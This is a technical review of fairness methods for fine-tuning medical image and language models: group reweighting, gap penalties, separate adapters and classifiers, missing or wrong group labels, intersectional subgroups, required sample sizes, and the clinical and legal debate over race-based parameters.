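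Sun and colleagues respond by measuring distributions as well as accuracy. They call methods with good accuracy but a high EMD "stereotyping", because such methods predict the most common answer and miss the spread around it. They cite CuMA's lower EMD as evidence that it does better.

A low EMD is reassuring only if researchers calculate it within each group. Cao and colleagues calculate it for all respondents to a question together, because too few people share any one complete profile. Suppose 70% of group A and 30% of group B agree with a statement, and the groups are the same size. A model that predicts everyone in A agrees and everyone in B disagrees gets the overall figure of 50% right, so its EMD is zero even though it has stereotyped both groups. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that demographic conditioning may reproduce stereotypes. They say the method should not be used to replace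 representative surveys, infer an individual's beliefs or support high-stakes decisions.

Dialect adapters raise the same problem. Held and colleagues caution that dialects vary between communities, so an average improvement may not reach every speaker. DADA addresses this by responding to the features in a sentence rather than to a dialect label. Painter and colleagues warn that rule-based rewriting can produce stereotyped or exaggerated dialect. In their results, the training method that scored highest for listed dialect features produced text that judges found less dialectal than text from the other two methods, which suggests that exaggeration doesn't sound authentic. Painter and colleagues want speakers to have the option of a reply in their own variety, without assuming that everyone would choose it.

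## Do separate parameters do better than one shared adapter?

Separate adapters do not reliably do better than one shared adapter. On one eye dataset with equally large groups, separate adapters raised the score of the worst-served group. On chest X-rays, they performed worse for the smaller groups than a single pooled adapter did. The alternative is to keep one shared adapter and change the training objective, but the evidence for that is also limited. No study appears to have compared the two approaches using small adapters on the same patients.

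### One adapter with a different objective

#### Reweighting groups and penalizing the gap

In *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one LoRA adapter for all patients and tried two changes to the loss. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads both images and text, to detect glaucoma in eye photographs. The main groups were non-Hispanic patients (90.3% of the data), Hispanic patients (4.3%) and patients of unknown ethnicity (5.4%).

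The first change, group reweighting, gives small groups more influence:

loss = Σ w_s L_s, with w_s = min(N/N_s, 10)

L_s is the average loss in group s, N_s is the group's size and N is the size of the whole dataset. Non-Hispanic patients get a weight of about 1.1. Hispanic patients would get 23, but weights are capped at 10 because larger ones made training unstable.

The other change adds a penalty for the accuracy gap:

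loss = L + λ (highest group accuracy − lowest group accuracy)

Accuracy changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. The penalty instead uses the average probability the model gives to the correct answer. If this is 0.60 in one group and 0.50 in another, a λ of 0.5 adds 0.05 to the loss. The penalty shrinks equally whether the worst-served group improves or the best-served group gets worse, and only the ordinary loss L discourages the second outcome.

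| Method | Overall accuracy | Non-Hispanic | Hispanic | Unknown | Accuracy gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained final layer | 50.15 | 50.00 | 53.95 | 50.00 | 3.95 |
| Plain LoRA | 53.50 | 53.41 | 56.58 | 52.78 | 3.80 |
| Gap penalty, λ = 0.5 | 53.55 | 53.47 | 57.89 | 51.85 | 6.04 |
| Reweighting | 53.15 | 53.14 | 53.95 | 52.78 | 1.17 |
| Both | 53.45 | 53.36 | 56.58 | 52.78 | 3.80 |

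Gu and colleagues report that reweighting cut the disparity by 69%, but no group gained from it. The percentages fit a test set with 76 Hispanic patients, of whom plain LoRA diagnosed 43 correctly and the reweighted version 41. That difference of two patients accounts for the entire reduction. Hispanic patients, the minority group, already had the most accurate diagnoses, so the method narrowed the gap by making their diagnoses less accurate.

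The overall accuracy of 53.15% is also close to chance. Gu and colleagues don't report what share of patients had glaucoma, so we don't know how accurate a model would be if it gave every patient the same answer. In Li and colleagues' glaucoma data, where 49% of patients had the disease, that model could reach 51%. Sampling error on 2,000 test patients is about ±2.2 points, so the adapter probably did better than random guessing, but not by much.

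The images contain far more information than that. *Efficient Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (Parkhimchyk, 2026) used a glaucoma dataset with the same size, split and racial mix, probably the same one. Much smaller image models reached AUCs of 75.0 to 81.8% on it when trained on all groups together. An AUC of 80% typically goes with an accuracy of about 72% when half the patients are ill. A small gap between groups is weak evidence of fairness when the model has barely learned the task.

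The gap penalty gave erratic results, with a gap of 2.10 points at λ = 0.1, 6.04 at 0.5 and 2.01 at 1.0. Gu and colleagues attribute the 6.04-point gap to over-optimizing for the minority. Chance is a simpler explanation, since they ran each setting once and changing the prediction for one Hispanic patient changes that group's accuracy by 1.3 points.

#### Evening out the losses

Sukumaran, Romero-Soriano and colleagues (2024), in *FairLoRA*, penalized differences in loss instead of accuracy. Despite the name, their method has no group-specific parameters and is unrelated to Li and colleagues' FairLoRA. It minimizes

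L + λ Σ (L_g − L̄)²

where L_g is the average loss in group g and L̄ is the mean of the group losses. Working out the gradient shows that this is a form of reweighting that adjusts itself during training. If group g makes up a share p_g of the data, its loss has an effective weight of

p_g + 2λ(L_g − L̄)

Suppose two equally large groups have losses of 0.2 and 0.6. At λ = 1, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, so training concentrates on the worse-served group. At λ = 2, they are −0.3 and 1.3, and the negative weight means that training raises the loss of the better-served group. Sukumaran and colleagues searched values of λ from 0.01 to 100 and report never seeing the model settle into equally poor performance for everyone.

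The groups in these experiments were categories of object, not groups of people. On GeoDE, a set of photographs of 40 kinds of object from six world regions, the penalty raised CLIP's F1 on its worst category from 87.2 to 88.9 and slightly improved overall accuracy. Gains with two other image models, DINO and ViT, were no larger than the variation between runs. On Waterbirds, where the model has to tell land birds from water birds, the penalty lowered ViT's worst F1 from 82.1 to 80.5.

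The closest thing to a demographic test grouped the bird photographs by background, land or water. With CLIP, the difference in true positive rates between backgrounds fell from 43.9 to 37.8 points. It barely changed with DINO, and with ViT the change was well within the noise. The penalty might work for patients, but these experiments don't test that.

#### Removing demographic information

*FairLLaVA* tries to remove information about the patient's age, sex and race from the model's internal representation of an X-ray. Xu and colleagues did the opposite with their skin experts, rewarding a strong link between group and expert.

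During training, a small classifier φ reads a middle layer of the model and tries to identify the patient's group. The LoRA adapter then learns to write good reports while reducing

average log φ(a_i | h_i) − average log φ(a_i | h_j)

where a_i is patient i's group, h_i is the model's representation of that patient and h_j is its representation of another patient. If the classifier gives the patient's true sex a probability of 0.9 from the patient's own representation and 0.5 from other people's, the difference is 0.59. It reaches zero when the patient's own representation is no more revealing than anyone else's. The classifier and adapter take turns updating, so the classifier keeps looking for whatever information remains.

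The table compares reports on X-rays from the Boston collection. RadGraph-F1 measures how well the findings in a report match the radiologist's, and GREEN is a language model's score for clinically important errors. Higher is better on both. LLaVA-Rad is an existing medical model, and resampling balances the groups by repeating or dropping examples.

| Measure | LLaVA-Rad | Reweighting | Resampling | FairLLaVA |
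| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RadGraph-F1, overall | 29.80 | 20.76 | 25.55 | 28.52 |
| Race gap | 6.20 | 5.27 | 7.66 | 3.50 |
| Age gap | 19.97 | 8.58 | 7.49 | 5.60 |
| GREEN, overall | 35.82 | 24.38 | 34.61 | 34.32 |
| Race gap | 8.02 | 5.50 | 15.25 | 9.97 |
| Age gap | 16.91 | 14.93 | 16.05 | 12.29 |

FairLLaVA narrowed the age gap on both RadGraph-F1 and GREEN, with a small drop in overall quality. For race, the gap in RadGraph-F1 nearly halved, but the gap in GREEN grew by about two points. The confidence intervals were wide, and the test data included only 77 Asian and 51 Hispanic patients. Because overall scores fell, some of the narrowing could also come from worse results for the better-served groups. On PadChest, a Spanish collection, FairLLaVA slightly improved overall quality but barely narrowed the age gap, which went from 31.5 to 30.5 on GREEN.

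Reweighting by group size did much worse here, perhaps because it gave extra influence to Black patients, whom the models already served well. Black patients got the best reports from almost every model, although White patients were more than twice as numerous. Their better scores are also a problem for the simplest argument for group-specific adapters, which assumes that the majority does best because it dominates training.

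Removing demographic information can also discard useful evidence about disease, as Xu and colleagues warned. One version of *FairLLaVA* trains the group classifier first and then freezes it. This version produced worse reports, with a GREEN score of 33.1 instead of 34.1 when the method targeted age, apparently because the fixed classifier caused clinically useful features to be removed along with demographic ones.

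### LoRA and full fine-tuning since 2024

In 2024, Ding and colleagues found no consistent sign that LoRA makes models less fair. If it did, a shared adapter would be a poor starting point whatever its training objective. The result could depend on the base model. On face photographs, LoRA looked less fair than full fine-tuning with ViT-Base, but not with the larger Swin-v2-Large.

Later results are consistent with this. Sukumaran and colleagues found no systematic harm to fairness from LoRA in image models. On Waterbirds, plain LoRA had a smaller gap between categories than full fine-tuning with all three models (for example, 15.9 points compared with 23.9 with DINO). On GeoDE, its gap was smaller with only one of the three. They cite an earlier study of language models in which LoRA became as fair as full fine-tuning only at higher ranks, but they saw no such trend. In Parkhimchyk's tests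 of pooled models on racially balanced eye data, race gaps were 7.6 to 8.3 points with full fine-tuning and 7.5 to 9.7 with small adapters.

### Small adapters, separate or pooled

Parkhimchyk's master's thesis at York University in Toronto is the most direct test of group-specific adapters on medical images. It extends a 2024 workshop paper. The adapters are visual prompts, which are trainable vectors that a frozen vision transformer processes alongside the pieces of the image. They usually make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. Parkhimchyk tests a basic version and two variants. One variant adds gates that control the prompts' influence at each layer, and the other, E2VPT, adds extra prompts inside the attention mechanism.

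All patients share the prompts and the final classifier in the pooled condition, while each race group has its own in the separate condition. Everything else stays frozen, so in the separate condition one group's gradients never update parameters that another group uses. This prevents the interference that FairLoRA allows through its shared matrices.

The table gives the average change in AUC from switching to separate prompts, across all three kinds of prompt and every pretrained model (15 combinations for the X-rays and nine for each eye dataset).

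| Data | Training images (Asian / Black / White) | Asian | Black | White | Accuracy gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays | 27,721 / 54,095 / 276,122 | −1.7 | −1.3 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Eye images, unbalanced | 601 / 1,027 / 5,372 | −1.9 | −0.2 | +1.2 | −1.5 |
| Eye images, balanced | 700 / 700 / 700 | +0.3 | +1.9 | +1.8 | −1.7 |

On the X-rays, separate prompts lowered the AUC of both Asian and Black patients in all 15 combinations. The majority gained slightly. This is the reverse of what group-specific parameters are meant to do, and it can't be a simple shortage of data, because even the Asian group had almost 28,000 training images. By the theory of decoupled classifiers, more data makes separation more attractive if the groups need different parameters. The losses therefore suggest that the race groups need nearly the same parameters for reading X-rays. (The pooled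 model also had 109,024 images from patients of other races, which gave it a further advantage.)

On the balanced eye data, by contrast, separate prompts raised the AUC of Black patients, the worst-served group, by 1.1 to 3.5 points in all nine combinations, and the gap narrowed every time. The AUC of Asian patients, the best-served group, stayed about the same. This is the best evidence so far that small, fully isolated adapters can narrow a gap by improving results for the worst-served group.

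The result still rests on one test set with 300 patients per group, so any chance quirks in that sample affect all nine combinations. Parkhimchyk gives a standard deviation of about 1.1 points for Black patients' AUC, but the usual formula gives about 2.4 if half of them were ill. The search for training settings could also have favoured separate prompts, because it began with the smallest group's data and carried the best settings over to larger sets.

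On the unbalanced eye data, the average gap narrowed mostly because performance fell for the better-served groups. With E2VPT on one model, for example, the gap fell from 10.8 points to 7.6. The AUC fell from 86.4% to 82.6% for Asian patients and from 75.6% to 75.0% for Black patients, and rose by half a point for White patients.

#### Does it matter whose images the adapter sees?

In another of Parkhimchyk's experiments, every adapter trained on 1,000 X-rays. The pooled adapter used 250 from each of four race groups, while each separate adapter used only X-rays from its own group. Each separate adapter therefore had four times as many examples from the patients it would serve. A hospital with few minority patients couldn't provide that advantage.

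Separate parameters made very little difference. Averaged over the 15 combinations of prompt and model, AUC changed by −0.1 points for Asian patients, +0.3 for Black patients and −0.8 for White patients. Some combinations fit the thesis's conclusion that separate adaptation helps minorities most when data are scarce, but the average changes are close to zero. For these X-rays, 750 images from other groups helped about as much as 750 more from the patient's own group.

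#### Error rates, score scales and training time

Separate prompts did better on one measure of missed disease, the false positive rate for the label "no finding". With E2VPT, the gap in this rate between race groups shrank on all five pretrained models, for example from 14.3 points to 8.6 and from 13.0 to 9.3. (The thesis's X-ray tables appear to swap the headings for this gap and the AUC gap, since the numbers labelled as false positive gaps match the differences between the group AUCs.) The other kinds of prompt had mixed results. Lower AUCs alongside more even error rates suggest that the separate models' scores had shifted. Group-specific thresholds on the pooled model might have the same effect without the loss of AUC.

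Separate models can also produce scores that aren't comparable across groups. When each group had its own final classifier on one frozen model, every group's AUC on the balanced eye data stayed the same or rose, but AUC for all patients together fell from 84.4% to 79.6%. The classifiers ranked patients well within each group, but their scores were on different scales, so a clinic couldn't fairly apply one threshold to everybody or use the scores to decide whom to see first.

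Parkhimchyk gives training time more weight than fairness and treats AUC differences of up to one point as ties. Training an E2VPT adapter for Asian patients alone took 5.1 hours, compared with 47.8 for pooled training, and lowered AUC by about one point. That saves time for a clinic that serves only one group, but a hospital that serves everyone has to train an adapter for each group. Since training time depends mainly on the number of images, the hospital's total would be close to that of pooled training.

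### Separate parts in fully trained networks

Tan and colleagues tested separation on a ResNet-18, training every weight. Their simplest version trains one network on pooled data, then gives each group its own final classifier on top of the shared features. They also tested several ways of changing the objective, so their study comes closest to comparing the two approaches directly. The table gives the AUC of the worst-served group, averaged over three runs.

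| Test | Pooled | Group information removed | Worst group prioritized | Separate final classifiers | FairSDE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skin, gender | 82.78 | 82.93 | 83.42 | 82.20 | 83.48 |
| Skin, age | 75.13 | 72.88 | 74.48 | 73.73 | 76.03 |
| Chest X-ray, gender | 81.53 | 79.42 | 81.43 | 81.62 | 81.92 |
| Chest X-ray, race | 81.70 | 81.27 | 81.39 | 81.89 | 82.17 |
| Eye, gender | 80.54 | 81.77 | 80.66 | 84.21 | 81.20 |
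| Eye, race | 78.13 | 78.25 | 78.83 | 80.44 | 78.61 |

Separate final classifiers had their best result on the eye dataset, Harvard-GF, where they cut the gender gap from 2.36 points to 0.42 and raised the worst-served group's AUC by 3.7 points. When the same data was grouped by race, they raised the worst-served group's AUC by 2.3 points, but the gap grew from 6.58 to 7.17 because the best-served group gained more. On the skin dataset, Ham10000, they widened the age gap from 13.05 to 14.68 and lowered the worst-served age group's AUC.

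Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to the balance of Harvard-GF, which has equally large race groups and nearly equal numbers of men and women. That agrees with Parkhimchyk's result, but the two studies appear to use the same 3,300 eye patients, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be with separate datasets. A gain of 3.7 points is surprisingly large for a change to the final layer alone. Retraining one shared final layer in the same way would show how much of the gain came from separating the groups.

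Changing the training objective was no more reliable. Removing group information and concentrating training on the group with the highest loss each lowered the worst-served group's AUC in three of the six tests. Fair Identity Normalization, which has separate shifts and scales for each group, lowered it in four.

#### How FairSDE works

FairSDE, Tan and colleagues' own method, also has a separate final classifier for each group, but it first reshapes the shared features to make the groups easier to tell apart. Training rewards a small network for recognizing the patient's group from the features, which is the reverse of FairLLaVA's goal. FairSDE also learns a vector, called a "virtual centre", that represents a typical case for each combination of group and diagnosis. Training moves each image's features towards the matching centre and away from the others, so that ill women, healthy women,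 ill men and healthy men form four distinct clusters.

Each group's classifier then trains only on that group's examples. The feature network still trains on examples from all groups, so gradients are separated by group only in the last layer, and groups can interfere with each other in the layers before it.

FairSDE also keeps the ordinary pooled model and chooses between the two for each group, using validation patients whom neither model saw in training. Tan and colleagues offer two rules. The greedy rule gives each group whichever model scored higher in validation. The other rule considers every combination and minimizes

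accuracy gap − λ × overall accuracy

while excluding any combination that leaves a group worse off than under the pooled model. With two groups there are only four combinations to check. Using the pooled model for everyone is always allowed, so the rule can never run out of options.

FairSDE scored 0.4 to 0.9 points higher than the pooled model for the worst-served group in all six medical tests, and it narrowed every gap between groups. It was the only method that never fell below the pooled model on these averages. But the gains were small, and the plain separate classifiers did considerably better on both eye tests.

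#### When validation picks the wrong model

The guarantee of no harm applies to the validation patients, and new patients can differ from them. In the second of three runs on the eye data, grouped by gender, FairSDE's classifiers were better for both groups on the test set, but neither rule chose them for both:

| Choice | Group 1 AUC | Group 2 AUC | Accuracy gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled model for both | 79.98 | 82.90 | 2.92 |
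| FairSDE's classifiers for both | 80.38 | 83.83 | 3.45 |
| Greedy rule's choice | 79.98 | 83.83 | 3.85 |
| Gap-minimizing rule's choice | 79.98 | 82.90 | 2.92 |

The greedy rule left the worse-served group with the pooled model and gave only the better-served group a better one, which produced the largest gap of the four. Under the other rule, both groups missed improvements. In the first run, the greedy rule chose FairSDE's classifier for group 2, although that classifier did 0.14 points worse than the pooled model on the test set. "No harm" therefore held on average but not in every run.

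The third run shows a different problem. For group 2, the gap-minimizing rule chose the pooled model, with an AUC of 82.02%, over FairSDE's classifier, which would have reached 83.13%. It did so because the pooled model brought group 2 down to within 0.15 points of group 1. No group did worse than under the pooled model, but group 2 missed an improvement of more than a point. The greedy rule avoids this because it never rejects a better model to narrow the gap.

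#### Fully separate models for skin disease

Xu and colleagues, who built the skin experts with one set of layers per group, trained a complete model for each group in a 2026 study in *Medical Image Analysis*. They used the same two skin collections and the same two kinds of network as before. Performance improved as they made more of the parameters group-specific, and fully separate models did best. On the collection grouped by age, the separate models had a higher F1 than a pooled network for both younger and older patients, and smaller gaps in error rates.

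Each group's model also trains on images from other groups, however. Each training image gets a weight between 0 and 1 for the group the model will serve. The weight depends on how close the image is to the boundary between diagnoses, where examples are most informative, and on how much it resembles images from the target group. To measure both, the method finds the smallest change to the image that would alter a classifier's prediction of the diagnosis or of the group. Resemblance to the target group mattered more than closeness to the diagnostic boundary, and combining the two worked best.

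The evidence for training on other groups' images was strongest for dark skin. Models trained only on dark-skin images diagnosed dark-skin patients worse than models trained on lighter-skin images, because the lighter-skin set was much larger. For lighter skin, adding images from other skin types helped at first but hurt once there were too many. The separate models worked because they also used other groups' images, which strict gradient isolation would have ruled out.

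Separate networks take more computing time and storage than a pooled model. Two groups need two full networks, and if each trains on weighted images from the whole dataset, training takes about twice as long, plus the time to calculate the image weights. Six groups would need about six times as much computing time and storage. Sharing the early layers reduced these requirements and kept much of the benefit.

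### From whole networks to adapters

Training a ResNet-18 has to adjust all of its about 11 million weights to the task. An adapter starts from a frozen model that already supplies most of the useful features, so it has less to learn from each group and less capacity to treat groups differently. The skin study's finding that more separation is better may therefore not apply to adapters.

Parkhimchyk's results suggest that separating more parameters doesn't work better. Fine-tuning a whole foundation model for each group usually worked less well than separating only the prompts. On the balanced eye data, fully separate models raised Black patients' AUC by an average of 0.4 points, compared with 1.9 for separate prompts, and narrowed the gap between groups for only one of three pretrained models. On the X-rays, Asian patients lost 2.1 points with fully separate models and 1.7 with separate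 prompts.

The disagreement probably arises partly because Xu and colleagues let each group's model learn from other groups' images, while Parkhimchyk's separate models were trained only on their own group's. Learning across groups may carry over better than the rest of the skin study, because accent adapters also worked best when the system mixed in what it had learned from other accents. A developer could test this by training each group's adapter twice, once on that group's patient data alone and once with weighted examples from the other groups added, and comparing both versions with a reweighted shared adapter.

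## What happens when a person's group is unknown, wrong or one of several?

When a person's group is unknown, the model has to blend the groups' parameters or guess which to use, and both options lose some of the benefit of separating them. A wrong label can do more harm, because the person gets parameters trained for another group. Few datasets have enough patients to train separate parameters for people who belong to several groups.

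Group-specific parameters usually require a label for each patient's group, in training to select which parameters to update and at diagnosis to select which to apply. Medical records often lack this label. In the eye dataset that Li and colleagues built for FairLoRA, preferred language is unknown for 1.9% of patients, more than the 1.6% who prefer Spanish.

Mistakes in the group labels in the training data harm small groups most. Suppose clerks recorded 1% of the English speakers in this dataset as Spanish speakers. That would add about 154 people to a group of 267, so more than a third of the examples training the Spanish parameters would come from English speakers. Recording 1% of the Spanish speakers as English speakers would add about three people to a group of more than 15,000.

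Some people don't fit one label. The eye dataset has three race groups and no category for patients of mixed race. FairLoRA's formula could give such a patient half of one group's scaling values and half of another's, but Li and colleagues describe training only with codes for a single group.

### Substitutes for a missing label

The earlier example with one shared number shows the loss from each substitute. Group A needed an effective weight of 1.0, group B needed 0.2, and the loss was half the squared error. Suppose both groups have reached their targets and A makes up 90% of patients.

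| What the model uses | A's loss | B's loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The correct label | 0 | 0 |
| The wrong label | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| Population shares (90:10) | 0.003 | 0.259 |
| An equal average of both groups | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| A detector that is right 80% of the time | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| A router that favours the right group 80% of the time and gives the favoured group 80% of the weight | 0.051 | 0.051 |

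Weighting the groups' parameters by population share gives the lowest average loss of any single setting for everybody, but does so by giving B almost the same parameters as A. This did little harm in FairLoRA's own test, probably because the groups' values had nearly the same effect. An equal average, which MAS-LoRA uses for unknown accents, treats the groups alike but raises the average loss more when they need very different parameters.

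A detector or a router can keep more of the benefit if the group can be inferred from the input. In this example, a detector that is right less than 75% of the time does worse than the equal average. Under FairNet's condition, rare groups need an especially accurate detector. A learned router, like the one in the skin experts, needs labels only during training but loses exact gradient isolation. Both methods also infer information that patients may have chosen not to disclose.

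### A group of 267 people

Of the roughly 267 Spanish speakers in the eye dataset, about 187 are in the training data, or 62 at each of the three sites. About 53 are available for testing, or 18 per site.

A full rank-12 adapter for a single matrix has almost 100 trained values for every Spanish-speaking patient in the training data. FairLoRA uses only 12 scaling values per matrix, or one for about every 16 of these patients. This difference is a good reason to keep the group-specific part small.

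### Combinations of groups

Three races, three language groups, two ethnicities and two genders make 36 combinations, or cells. An even split would put about 463 patients in each, but the real cells are very uneven. Regardless of how the attributes are related, the 187 Spanish speakers in the training data are spread across 12 cells, an average of 16 people per cell, or five per cell at each site. If the attributes were unrelated, the whole dataset would be expected to contain about 6,270 White, English-speaking, non-Hispanic women and less than one Asian, Spanish-speaking, Hispanic man.

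One adapter per cell is therefore impractical. The alternative is to train one module for each value of each attribute and add the four that apply to a patient, as PARADE does for survey answers. This takes 10 modules instead of 36, and every Spanish speaker's data helps train the Spanish module.

FairLoRA's code currently handles only one attribute at a time. Li and colleagues suggest giving each attribute its own set of scaling values but leave this for future work. Until then, a hospital that wanted to adjust for both race and language would need two models, which could give different predictions for the same patient.

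#### What addition can't represent

A sum of separate effects can't represent an effect that exists only in a combination. Suriyakumar and colleagues give an example with 101 people, in which the correct answer depends on sex and age together:

| Group | People | Correct answer | Errors without group information | Errors with added sex and age effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young women | 24 | Negative | 0 | 24 |
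| Young men | 25 | Positive | 25 | 0 |
| Older women | 25 | Positive | 25 | 0 |
| Older men | 27 | Negative | 0 | 0 |

Adding the effects cuts total errors from 50 to 24, but every young woman now gets the wrong answer. No choice of effects can get all four groups right. The scores for young men and older women have the same sum as the scores for young women and older men, because each sum includes each sex effect and each age effect once. So the scores in one pair can't both be positive while the scores in the other are both negative.

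Adapter modules are less limited than this, because later layers of a network can turn a sum into a more complicated effect. But all groups share those layers, so a rare combination of attributes has little influence on how they transform the sum. Within a single layer, giving each of the 36 cells its own scaling value would allow 36 different settings, while sums of attribute effects have only seven free parameters. A developer could add a module for any combination that has enough patients to train it.

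Removing information about several attributes is also difficult, because applying a separate projection for each one can delete useful information as well. *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (Cui, Wang and Ning, 2026) addresses this problem in systems that recommend films and other items. Each projection deletes the directions in the model's representation that reveal one attribute. Cui, Wang and Ning use a gate to blend the projections instead of applying them in turn, then add LoRA experts to restore accuracy. They report less leakage of demographic information on two datasets, with competitive accuracy. However, if the gate splits its weight evenly between two projections, each attribute's signal may shrink by only half, and a classifier could still detect it.

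#### Telling a real gap from noise

With 36 cells, chance alone will make some appear badly served. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) argues that ordinary fairness training then reduces accuracy to correct gaps that don't exist. It proposes counting only the "significant excess", the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero.

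Suppose a model finds 60% of the ill patients in one cell and 80% of those in the rest of the population. If the cell has 20 ill patients, the 95% margin of error is about ±21 points, so the 20-point gap counts as zero. If it has 200, the margin is about ±7 points, and the gap exceeds it by about 13 points.

The paper's training method, SAFER, penalizes gaps mainly where the evidence for them is strong. It keeps the significance threshold fixed within each update, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making a gap look more uncertain instead of smaller. In tests with many small groups, SAFER had a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than the methods it was compared with.

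An excess of zero doesn't show that the model works well for a group. The smallest cells are the least likely to show a significant gap, however badly the model performs on them. The overall score also averages the excess over all cells, so a 13-point excess in one of 36 cells adds less than 0.4 points to the score.

### Can knowing the group make a model worse?

Fully separate models can harm some groups, and Suriyakumar and colleagues found that adding group membership as an input can too. With logistic regression, this standard approach significantly failed their test for at least one group on four of six clinical datasets when they measured error rates, and on five of six for AUC.

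The test, which they call "fair use", checks Ustun and colleagues' two conditions on held-out patients: no group should do better with a generic model trained without group attributes, or by reporting a different group. A model that fails gives people a reason to withhold their group or lie about it. To show harm, the researcher assumes that the personalized model is at least as good and checks whether the data contradict this. (The paper's printed inequality is the wrong way round for this purpose.)

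One case study used data from 2,066 intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury, about half of whom died. Adding sex and race to a model that predicted death lowered the overall error rate by 1.4 percentage points. It lowered the rate by 8.1 points for White men but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men of other races. Men in the last group would have had an error rate 5.6 points lower if they had reported any other race.

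The same case also gives some support to separate parameters. A model with sex and race as inputs had an error rate of 55.5% for Black women, worse than random guessing. A model trained only on Black women improved on the generic model by 33.1 points. The test set had only about 410 patients across six groups, so the size of this gain is very uncertain.

#### How many people a test needs

Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, ask when data can show that group attributes help *every* group. They derive a minimum sample size for yes-or-no predictions. If the researcher accepts an error probability of 25%, each of d equally large groups needs at least

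n = ln(1 + d) / ln(1 + ε²)

people, where ε is the smallest gain in accuracy worth having. For a gain of 5 percentage points, this is about 645 people per group with four groups and 1,400 with 32. A gain of one point with four groups would take about 16,000 per group. The eye dataset's test sets contain about 93 patients per cell on average.

The formula may overestimate the number of people needed for adapters. Its ε² term is appropriate for two models that disagree about every patient. If they disagreed about only 10% of patients, the same calculation would give about a tenth of that number.

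Cornelis and colleagues apply the theory to hospital data from MIMIC-III, predicting whether patients would stay longer than three days. Adding age and race raised accuracy by 0.6 points for older White patients and 0.4 for younger ones, but lowered it by 0.3 points for older non-White patients and 2.2 for younger ones. Even with 13,337 patients in the test set, no statistical test could reliably detect effects of the size the researchers were looking for. When the model predicted the length of stay itself, all four groups gained, and younger non-White patients gained most. The effect of group information can therefore depend on how researchers frame the task.

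A demographic profile can also change predictions without improving them. *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026) gave a language model people's demographic attributes along with one day of their movements. Out of 1,000 predictions, 22 were right only with the attributes and 30 only without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The attributes also didn't help when the model had no movement history.

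### Training when the developer can't see the labels

Privacy rules may stop a developer from seeing anyone's group. Kamalaruban and colleagues divide the work between a developer, who has images with task labels, and a compliance officer, who has different images with group labels. Each keeps their data and classifiers private, and they exchange only adapters.

They tested three ways to use the officer's adapter. One subtracts it from the model to make the model "forget" the group, one trains the two adapters against each other, and one is the orthogonality penalty described earlier. The task was to recognize an attribute in face photographs, and the groups were men and women. The table shows the difference in true positive rates, in percentage points:

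| Task | Ordinary LoRA | Subtraction | Adversarial training | Orthogonality penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 40 | 7.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| Bald | 43.3 | 42.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Smiling | 4.2 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Wearing a hat | 2.8 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The orthogonality penalty substantially narrowed the gap only on baldness, where it also raised F1 from 0.713 to 0.749. Adversarial training closed nearly as much of that gap but lowered F1 to 0.462. However, the penalty's result depends on very few people. The rates imply that its model identified every bald woman in the test set while classifying only about 0.04% of women as bald, which is at most 13 women in a test set of about 30,000 photographs.

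*Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Representation Fine-Tuning*, a paper from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, tests the same three ideas and adds entropy maximization. Orthogonality and entropy maximization consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning on overall performance and fairness, but subtraction was ineffective. The fairness methods did worse on some measures, including the ratio of the groups' false positive rates.

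Under this arrangement, the developer can't train group-specific parameters because it doesn't know which group each task example belongs to. The result is also hard to check, because measuring missed diagnoses by group requires the diagnosis and the group for the same patients, and neither party has both. Exchanging only adapters doesn't guarantee privacy. In FairLoRA, for example, a hospital that returns the Spanish scaling values unchanged may reveal that it had no Spanish-speaking patients in that round.

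### The dispute over treating patients differently by group

#### Race in kidney equations

Kidney specialists have already debated the use of a group-specific parameter in a much simpler model. Doctors estimate kidney function from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. A widely used 2009 equation multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, which would raise an estimate of 18 to about 21. US patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant at 20 or below, so the multiplier could delay that start for a Black patient.

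In 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended an equation for kidney function that does not include race, but it tends to underestimate kidney function in Black patients and overestimate it in others. The task force also recommended wider use of cystatin C, another substance in the blood, whose relation to kidney function depends less on race. Adapters for demographic groups might likewise become unnecessary if doctors could measure whatever makes the groups differ.

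Suriyakumar and colleagues similarly conclude from their results that a model should include race only where there is evidence that it improves predictions. Race may stand in for living conditions or access to care, and a model that uses it can make the resulting differences in health look natural. They would still collect data on race, because nobody can measure a gap between groups without knowing who belongs to each one.

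Using group information at diagnosis is most justified where the correct answer differs between groups, as with haemoglobin thresholds for men and women. It is less justified for race in X-rays, where separate prompts lowered AUC for Asian and Black patients.

#### US law

In the United States, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, including most hospitals. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health care based on race, national origin, sex, age or disability. A 2024 rule from the federal health department required hospitals and other covered organizations to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use these characteristics as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination. As issued, the rule did not ban such tools outright.

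FairLoRA is clearly a tool of this kind when it uses race to choose scaling values. A shared adapter trained with group weights is different because it uses race only in training, not at diagnosis. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to its results.

#### The EU's rule on sensitive data

European law now explicitly allows some use of sensitive data to correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since the summer of 2026, amends the AI Act and describes bias detection and correction as a "substantial public interest". The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data for this purpose. The amendment extends this permission to organizations that use those systems, and to the providers and users of other AI systems and models.

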